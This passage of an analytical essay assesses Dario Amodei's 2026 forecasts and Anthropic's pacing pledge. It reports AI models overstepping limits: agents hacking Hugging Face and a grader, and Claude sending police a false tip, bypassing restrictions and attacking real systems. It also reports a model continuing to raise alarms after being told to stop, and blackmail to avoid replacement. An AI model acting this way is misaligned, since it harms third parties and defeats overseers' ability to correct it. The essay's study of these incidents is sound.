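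Even where total employment grows, beginners may not benefit. The 10% of legal work that AI leaves to people could be advising clients and appearing in court, which firms don't give to first-year lawyers. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about document review, the work many of them start with.

AI may eventually do the remaining 10% too. If powerful AI as Amodei defines it existed and cost less than a salary, people would have no share of most office work left to expand. The Jevons argument is therefore much more convincing for today's AI than for the AI he forecasts.

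Many economists expect something slower or milder. TD Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, thinks widespread job losses are unlikely and expects gradual change, according to BNN Bloomberg's *TD Economics sees AI-induced 'job apocalypse' as unlikely despite concerns* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the net effect as still uncertain, because AI can replace workers but can also raise productivity and so increase demand for labour. It adds that firms have adopted AI only modestly so far and that some use it as an excuse for redundancies they wanted to make anyway. In earlier technological revolutions, new jobs made up for the lost ones.

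Employers' expectations are mixed. In a euro-area survey that Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth than others. Growing firms may be more likely to buy AI, so this doesn't show that AI creates jobs. But French firms in a separate survey by the bank expected AI to reduce employment moderately over three years, according to Genre and Parpais.

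*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the US could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces. But about 11 million workers might have to change occupation, and only about one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. This forecast is milder than Amodei's for the total number of jobs, but not for the workers who would have to move. If the same change took five years instead of ten, twice as many people would need retraining each year.

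The precedents are the best argument for these milder forecasts, and the strongest reply is Amodei's point about breadth. The 2026 data don't settle the question, because today's AI is not yet the kind he thinks would break the pattern.

### Lost livelihoods alongside cures

In Amodei's account, the same rise in AI capability leads to both the cures and the job losses. An AI that can plan experiments, read the results and write up a clinical trial can also do most of what a junior analyst does. The economy could grow quickly and medicine could improve while many people lose their incomes, so neither growth nor new drugs would be evidence that this danger had passed.

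By Amodei's own dates, the job losses would come before the medical advances. His January forecast of job losses ends in January 2031, and the medical advances in his 2024 essay would arrive between 2031 and 2036. This order makes sense because a company can use a new model for office work within days of its release, while a new drug has to go through trials. Some people who lose their jobs would therefore wait years for the medical benefits and might not be able to afford them.

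Sofosbuvir, the drug that came too late for Amodei's father, cost $84,000 a course when it reached the American market, and many state health programmes for people on low incomes restricted it to patients whose livers were already badly damaged. Many Americans get health insurance through their employer, so losing an office job could mean losing access to a cure. In 2024 Amodei wrote that he was less confident about AI reducing inequality than about it inventing new technologies.

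Conversely, if companies move so slowly that office jobs last longer than Amodei expects, slow-moving hospitals and regulators will probably delay the cures as well.

### His remedies

Amodei wants better data on which jobs AI is changing, available soon enough to act on. Anthropic publishes an index that sorts requests to Claude by the work task they relate to. The index can't count people who never got hired, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues used it alongside payroll records that could. They point out that US government surveys either don't collect such detail or have samples too small to follow groups like young programmers. Collecting better data is the easiest of Amodei's proposals to support, because it would be useful whoever turns out to be right about jobs.

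He also wants AI companies to steer their customers towards using AI to do more with the same staff, rather than to do the same work with fewer people. He concedes that the market will produce both and claims only that steering "may buy us some time". He suggests that employers find new roles for people whose jobs AI takes over. He thinks that in the long run very rich companies might keep paying employees who no longer contribute anything in the usual economic sense. A company in a competitive market would find that hard to justify to its shareholders.

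Philanthropy is the remedy Amodei has backed with his own money. In January he wrote that all of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is mostly equity in the company. Employees have also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and Anthropic is matching those gifts. The shares employees keep could still put pressure on safety decisions. Amodei criticised other wealthy people in technology for treating philanthropy as fraudulent or useless.

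The founders' pledge is generous, but it is small compared with the problem Amodei forecasts. If each of the seven founders owned 1% of Anthropic, 80% of their combined stake would be worth about $98 billion at the closing price on its first day of trading. If two million people lost jobs paying $50,000 a year, they would lose $100 billion in wages every year. The gift would cover those wages for about one year if all of it were spent on them.

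Amodei accepts that governments will have to redistribute wealth and favours progressive taxes, either general or aimed at the very large profits he expects AI companies to make. He tells billionaires that if they don't support a good version of such a tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". A tax on profits raises nothing until there are profits, and Kahn noted in January that Anthropic and most companies like it were still losing a great deal of money. If jobs disappear before the profits arrive, governments will have to borrow or use a broader tax. An American tax also wouldn't help a clerk in another country who loses work to an American model.

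Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would put less emphasis on cash. Irwin and Brown describe his proposal to spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services, because workers with several job offers can demand better pay and conditions. Many of those jobs require someone to be physically present, so powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, could not do them without robots. But most office staff trained for different work, so the plan would need good retraining.

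In May, Amodei and Dimon both supported government help with wages and retraining. Dimon's example was the assistance the US offered workers who lost jobs to foreign trade after the NAFTA agreement with Canada and Mexico. He admitted that it hadn't worked, because the government had made the benefits too hard to get.

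## Loss of control and the case of Claude's unintended actions

Unlike misuse and job losses, loss of control can't happen when an AI system does exactly what its user wants. In his January essay, Amodei argued that the way companies make AI models makes this possible, though he added that nothing in the essay was "intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood".

### How training can produce unwanted habits

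Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves they can look for the faulty line. A language model instead starts as an enormous set of adjustable numbers, which training repeatedly changes in whatever direction improves the model's score on examples and exercises. Amodei compares this to growing something rather than building it. The finished numbers determine what the model does, but people can't yet read them well enough to predict its behaviour in an unfamiliar situation.

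The score may also reward something slightly different from what the developers want. Suppose a model practises on 100 tasks and can complete five of them only by ignoring a restriction. If the grading program checks the results but not the methods, a model that ignores restrictions scores 100 and one that respects them scores 95, so training will favour ignoring restrictions.

Amodei also describes stranger possibilities. Models learn from text that includes many stories about AI systems that rebel, and a model might copy the characters' behaviour. A model might also wrongly conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to defeat everyone else.

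A flaw in a chatbot's behavior does little damage if the chatbot only answers questions. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, would act on the internet at 10 to 100 times human speed, and developers could run millions of copies. If one employee in a large company tends to ignore rules, the others can usually limit the damage, but copies of a model with that tendency would all tend to ignore the same rules and might do a lot of damage before anyone stepped in.

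This puts Amodei between two camps. Some people think a model trained to follow instructions will follow them, and he answers that models have already cheated and deceived people in tests. Others think training will inevitably produce an AI that seeks power, because power helps with almost any goal. He replies that they assume a model pursues one narrow goal single-mindedly, whereas real models have a jumble of habits and motives. Some of these pessimists object that they didn't assume single-mindedness but argued for it as a conclusion about AI far more capable than today's. Evidence from current models can't settle that dispute. But Amodei has to show much less than the pessimists do, because a few bad habits could be enough to make a sufficiently capable system dangerous.

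### The warning about a swarm of agents

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) applied this argument to a recent incident at OpenAI. During a pre-release test of a model's hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that graded it. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

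Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. Because AI progress is accelerating, he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be "capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to grow if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

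Amodei said that a swarm might be able to take over the internet by September 2027, not that one would. The danger also depends on the agents being about as badly aligned as OpenAI's were. If developers fix the misalignment, or notice the swarm and shut it down early, the takeover doesn't happen even if he is right about the capabilities.

Security experts mostly argued about what AI agents could do, according to the reactions collected in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026). Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei hadn't shown how it would work in practice.

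Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because it uses other people's devices, but a swarm of AI agents also needs models and a lot of computing power. If the agents use a commercial model, its provider can watch them and cut them off, and if they use an open model, someone has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His objection is a good one, but these limits would be weaker if the agents could run on computers they had broken into, and a company can cut off a swarm only after noticing it.

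Others thought a smaller disaster was realistic. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. The reference to "the entire internet" is therefore probably the weakest part of Amodei's warning, and a reader who rejects it can still worry about the rest.

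Much of the evidence in Amodei's favour comes from people who use AI for attacks. Researchers at the company Calif, for instance, used AI models to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without anyone clicking anything. The worm supports his claim about what agents can do, but not his claim that they might do it without instructions. The incident at OpenAI is some evidence for the second claim, although the agents were taking a hacking test with their safety classifiers switched off.

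### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The incidents that Anthropic reported on 9 October 2026 involved much less dramatic behaviour. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company describes four kinds of action:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token;
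- getting round limits in the tool that Claude uses to fetch web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but withheld the organisations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

The best-documented case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. It had seen nobody, and the page contained no description of the killer.

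According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but didn't forbid it to submit forms. The case is therefore partly a failure of instructions, but a person with the same instructions would almost certainly have known not to invent a witness statement about a murder. No list of prohibitions can cover everything, so developers need a model that behaves sensibly in situations the list doesn't cover.

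Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic notified the police 81 days after the tip was submitted, which is closer to three months than to the two that press reports describe.

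Nothing suggests that Claude would have resisted if an engineer had told it to stop. But nobody can stop or correct an action they don't know about, so the delay is more worrying than the tip. An AI system working continuously at 100 times human speed would complete about 22 years of human activity in 81 days.

In another case, Claude was supposed to stop before submitting forms on a government website, but it submitted them. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) mentions visa forms, apparently the same ones, and reports that the White House now requires disclosure. Anthropic calls most of the reported behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Training that rewards results without checking methods could produce this habit, although that doesn't prove it did so here.

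Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. Switching off the internet protects outsiders immediately but makes the tests less realistic, and some misbehaviour may show up only on live websites.

Anthropic had already added a safeguard in August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not have caught the false tip even if it had existed in July, because Claude was supposed to have web access and didn't break out of a testing environment.

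### Cyber tests that reached real systems

Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than incidents in which Claude attacked real computers during security tests. In these tests, evaluators ask a model to break into a practice network, which shows them how much it could help a real attacker.

| Tests | Should Claude have had internet access? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic | No, but a setup error gave it access | Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents |
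| Tests by the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the task's limits in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations |
| Example tasks on random web pages | Yes | Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false murder tip |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four incidents in the partner's tests. Claude had been falsely told that it was in a simulation without internet access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software that programmers download, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

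Human error contributed to these incidents. Someone set up the test wrongly, which gave Claude access to real systems, and Claude did what it had been asked to do in an environment it had good reason to think was fake. To test whether this explained Claude's behaviour, Anthropic edited one of the transcripts to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation. Anthropic reports that the model acknowledged a greater chance of real-world harm and attacked anyway. The setup error therefore doesn't explain why it carried on when it had more reason to think the systems were real.

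The same excuse about internet access doesn't apply to the British tests, because the institute, a government body that tests AI models, had switched it on deliberately. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and it took actions outside the scope of the test in 21% of the 43 runs. With so few runs, the true rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere between about 11% and 35%. The rate can't be applied to ordinary use, because the task was to hack something and the institute tested the model without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests.

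Anthropic was also slow to find the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) and reported three incidents on 30 July. The search missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They included an attack that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 carried out in January and that went unnoticed for about seven months.

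Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude may overlook behaviour that it is itself prone to.

### Why this is not evidence of an escape plan

A plan to escape human control would involve some goal beyond the assigned task, such as getting more computing power or avoiding replacement. Anthropic says the models in the four incidents kept trying to solve the assigned exercise, and in some cases tried to stop. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or conceal what it had done. Sending the false tip likewise gained Claude nothing except a finished task.

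In these cases, Claude did things its developers didn't want, on systems it had no permission to touch, and people took weeks or months to find out. This imperfect control is part of what Amodei's argument predicts. Claude's behaviour gives much less support to the part about goals that outlast a task, and his most alarming examples of coordination came from OpenAI's swarm.

Still, AI agents can cause harm without planning to. If one task in a million ended in a harmful action and people gave agents 100 million tasks a day, there would be 100 harmful actions a day. Most would probably be as minor as a tip that ends up marked as spam. But as agents get access to more important systems, the same failure rate could lead to far more damage.

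Researchers also test models in invented scenarios, where signs of independent goals are easier to find. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reported on one in which Anthropic was about to launch a model that seemed to have failed a safety test. Claude warned the company's leaders. A simulated Amodei reviewed the evidence and told Claude to stop, but it kept raising the alarm and helped an employee blow the whistle.

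Researchers construct such scenarios deliberately, so sceptics doubt how much the results can prove and ask what incentives a company has for publishing them. The lead researcher replied that the results still expose serious gaps in control and accountability. In January, Amodei answered this kind of objection by saying that ordinary training might contain similar traps by accident, which developers would recognise only afterwards. The misconfigured security tests are an example of an accidental trap, although they were tests rather than training.

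The whistleblowing scenario also shows why alignment differs from good behaviour. Many people would approve of an employee who kept warning about a failed safety test. But developers can't correct the mistakes of a model that overrules them whenever it is convinced it is right.

### What training has fixed and what it has missed

Anthropic's clearest success concerns blackmail. In tests from 2025, Claude Opus 4 read a fictional company's emails and learned that it would be replaced. It often responded with blackmail, in one case threatening to reveal an executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that the model resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios, and that other companies' models behaved similarly.

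Anthropic later blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself, which is close to Amodei's worry about stories of rebellion. According to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, the company says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on these tests, meaning none resorted to blackmail.

The Jerusalem Post reported that training on principles together with examples worked better than training on demonstrations alone. A model may memorise demonstrations as a student memorises past exam papers, without understanding the principles behind them. A perfect test score doesn't show whether a model has learned to behave well in general or only in situations like the test.

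Haiku 4.5, the first Claude model with a perfect score on the blackmail tests, also sent the police a false tip. The tests measured whether it would harm someone in a dramatic conflict over its own future, not whether it would notice during a dull task that a web form went to real detectives.

Researchers have found other failures since the progress on blackmail. A later post on Anthropic's alignment research blog describes agents in new simulated settings that altered records or mislabelled transcripts. In some cases the agent went against the user's instructions because of a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. These studies aim to turn vague worries into specific failures that developers can measure and guard against. With this approach, developers often discover a new kind of failure only after they have trained the previous one away.

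### AI that helps to build AI

The faster new models arrive, the less time there is to find and fix such failures. In June, Amodei wrote that AI could hardly produce one coherent line of code four years earlier but now wrote most of the code at the big AI companies. By September he believed AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. This process is called *recursive self-improvement*. Amodei thinks companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all", and it is one of his two main reasons for proposing a slowdown.

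Even if AI writes most of the code, research doesn't speed up by the same proportion. Suppose a researcher spends half the working week on code and AI takes over 80% of that half. The work then takes 60% as long, a speed-up of about 1.7 times, or less if someone has to check the code. The pace of research could rise sharply once AI also does other work, such as planning experiments and reading the results. If it took over 80% of that half too, the speed-up would be fivefold.

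The speed of AI development matters for control. Suppose a company needs seven months to find and correct a bad habit in its models. If it trains a new generation every 14 months, the correction is ready before the next one arrives. If AI helps it train a new generation every three months, two more generations will have the habit before the correction is ready, and each will be more capable than the last.

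Something similar seems to have happened with the attack in January. Anthropic took about seven months to find it, and by then it had moved from an early version of Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. Both later models also attacked real systems in tests by the same partner. If Anthropic had noticed the first attack promptly, it could have corrected the setup before those tests.

AI can also speed up the search for failures. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts, which no human team could have read. If correction sped up as much as development, the company in the example would be no worse off. But some of the work is hard to hand over to AI, such as deciding how a model should behave and whether to trust another model's report about it. Outside evaluators also need time to check the company's conclusions. Amodei worries that these slower parts of the work will fall behind.

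## The pledge to slow down and the pressures against it

Amodei wants to give that slower work time to catch up by slowing the training and release of frontier models, which he calls *pacing*. According to NPR, he promised at Nasdaq that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" with both to be confident that its models are safe and controllable.

Taken literally, the promise sets no minimum or maximum delay. If Anthropic never became confident in a model, it would have to hold that model back forever. But Amodei didn't say what evidence would count or who has to be convinced, so if the company felt confident on the day training ended, it could release the model the next morning and still keep its promise.

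The promise covers training as well as release. This matters because a model can do harm before it is released, for example if thieves copy it or it misbehaves while Anthropic's staff are using it.

In September, Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", only taking adequate time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it. On the day of the listing, he told CNBC that Anthropic was like a driver who could do 200 miles an hour and chooses 90. A journey that takes a year at 200 takes almost 27 months at 90. He probably didn't intend a calculation, but the extra 15 months fall within the "extra year or two" that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk. The comparison is therefore a fair standard for judging what Anthropic has done.

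### Coxon's resignation and the September plan

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reported the resignation in its newsletter and said that public attention to AI risk surged afterwards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on the day of the listing Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

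Many people who stayed at AI companies were worried too. In July, employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people have signed. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development, arguing that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

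Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gives two reasons, the speed of AI progress and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and doesn't present the essay as a reply to Coxon. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models then were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

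His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, roughly like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

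Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The agreement among companies needs government support, because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". Amodei probably has competition law in mind, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

The case for evaluators is that Anthropic decides what goes into its own reports, however long they are. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR employee-like access. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) also lists SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture among the embedded evaluators.

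OpenAI announced similar agreements with four outside organisations in mid-November, though it can ask them to delay publication. This is some of the best evidence for Amodei's "race to the top", because a rival adopted a specific practice within about two months of when he committed to it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the Hugging Face attack had also given OpenAI reason to want outside scrutiny, and a White House accord had recommended such steps to the whole industry.

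Other leaders quickly agreed in principle. By the evening of 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed the call to slow down, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. It is much easier for a company to endorse a slowdown for everyone than to agree to go first.

### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

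Eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) described in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* what Anthropic was doing on its own and what he wanted the law to require.

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the paragraph in which Amodei says that the run moved from November to January. Anthropic plans to use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if the company isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic may well have decided on the delay before he spoke at Nasdaq, since the run had been due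 in November.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) leads with this pause. Johnson conflates it with the training delay, as if the company were holding back a finished model for six weeks. Unlike the training delay, which has a provisional end date, the release pause ends only when its condition is met, so it is closer to what Amodei promised at Nasdaq.

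Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. In recent months it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and according to Nolan it is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. These reassignments got less attention than the delay, but they may matter more, because a delay alone gives a company more time for safety work without adding people to do it.

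Under the last voluntary measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and a small first step.

The law he proposes would go further by requiring companies to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. The waiting period would start at 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. The government could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Amodei wants any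 federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter in most areas.

### How six weeks can shrink to two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, put the training delay into its model of how AI will develop. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

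This is because Anthropic's staff keep looking for better training methods during those six weeks, using the models they already have. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have found since November. The research loses only the extra help the new model would have given in that time.

A simple formula shows how small that loss can be. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the current one does, going without it for 42 days sets research back by 42 × (1 − 1/*s*) days. The setback is 2 days if the new model speeds up research by 5% (*s* = 1.05) and 14 days if the speed-up is 50%. The AI Futures Project's model is far more complicated, but its estimate matches the formula's result for a speed-up of about 5 to 8%. The formula also suggests that the same delay would gain more time later on, once new models contribute more to research.

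Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The next Claude model still starts training six weeks late, and if Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal in that time, the delay will have been useful even if it postponed nothing else.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is nearly half of a three-month lead. But if research continues, Anthropic's knowledge falls behind by days, and the company mainly gives up six weeks of selling a better product. That commercial cost is real, but it does little to slow the race.

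The waiting periods have a greater effect because they apply again to each new AI model. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran their own estimates on the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | Lifland: delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Lifland: delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
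|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

A 60-day wait can cause a delay of 126 days because several models must wait in turn. Each wait adds less than 60 days to the delay, since researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of results are similar, but they come from the same underlying model, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland says the uncertainty is high. His figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If companies could exempt minor updates, they could make the same progress in small steps and wait much less.

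Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he wants. In the driving comparison, delaying a milestone that is a year away by two to four weeks is like driving at 186 to 193 miles an hour instead of 200. Even the proposed law, with delays of two to five months, would reduce the speed only to between 140 and 170.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had also compared AI development to driving, in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he thought Amodei was proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the only safe thing was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks he should have written 85 instead of 50. He assumes that once AI is improving itself, it might take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to 84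 days of delay, even if all research stopped during each one.

These critics want more than a longer wait. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China, resuming only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone couldn't be enough. Amodei thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI's benefits are great, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

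The disagreement is therefore mostly about how hard alignment is. If another year of work would solve most of the problem, Amodei's law gets perhaps a third of the way there, but the difference between 14 days and 90 hardly matters if alignment needs a decade.

### Who decides that a model is safe enough

For now, Anthropic decides whether it has met the conditions of its own pledge. Amodei wrote that the training delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", where "we" means the company. Anthropic also decides whether a model advances the frontier and so has to wait 14 days, and whether the classifiers are good enough to end the release pause.

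The evaluators can't overrule any of these decisions. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right that the evaluators lack that power, but he underestimates the effect of publicity. If Anthropic announced that it was confident in a model and METR's staff disagreed, they could say so publicly. The company would then have to explain itself to customers, journalists and legislators, and could be embarrassed into waiting.

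According to Johnson, Amodei suggests that under his proposed law, the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted. He is open to the government either capping the computing power that companies use for AI research or blocking models that reach a certain level of ability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers blocking models because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology.

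Lifland prefers the cap on computing power. A company that wants to train a blocked model has to persuade somebody that the model is safe, and Lifland thinks contested judgment calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. Computing power is much easier to measure. But a cap slows a careful company as much as a careless one, so it does nothing for the incentive Amodei cares about. Lifland still supports giving the government the power to block models, since he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work.

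### The trust, the founders and the employees

The directors are the people inside Anthropic who could overrule the chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares, the company must, as a public benefit corporation, balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

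This duty protects directors who want to delay a profitable model, but it doesn't specify when they should. A board that weighed the same interests and chose to release the model would usually have met its duty too, so the duty is less useful for forcing careless directors to change. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance these interests. Other people can't bring this claim, even if a model harms them.

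The stronger safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal story, the trust is opaque but can stop company decisions. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the choice of the remaining three directors. Outside shareholders therefore can't vote out a board that delays a model.

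The founders can dissolve the trust, however, if all seven agree and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights approve, NPR reports. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School says that in a dispute over whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee" and neutralise the trust's rights. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees get their own class of shares, which carries votes only on certain limited matters, probably including whether to overrule the trust.

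Because unanimity is required, one founder who sided with the trustees could save the trust, and one of the founders is the man who made the promise at Nasdaq. The structure therefore protects well against impatient investors but poorly against the founders changing their minds together. Mowshowitz expects the trust to gain power as founders leave. But he thinks it looks like a general good-governance body without a particular focus on AI safety, so the trustees might not object to a model that worried specialists.

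Formal power may also have little effect in a crisis. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls how OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The directors had the authority to fire him, but they couldn't run the company without its employees, who revolted. Investors also applied huge pressure. Altman was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

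Anthropic's staff could lose a lot of money if the company slows down. NPR estimates that its 5,300 employees hold a combined stake of $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, and that each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. If a delay cut the share price by 1%, the average employee would lose over $400,000 on paper. Many of them joined because they care about safety, and some will give most of their money away. Even so, they have a large financial interest in a decision that they are supposed to make on other grounds.

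### What delay costs the company

Tallarita also expects pressure from the market. He says that if Anthropic makes safety decisions that hurt profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reasons to press the company.

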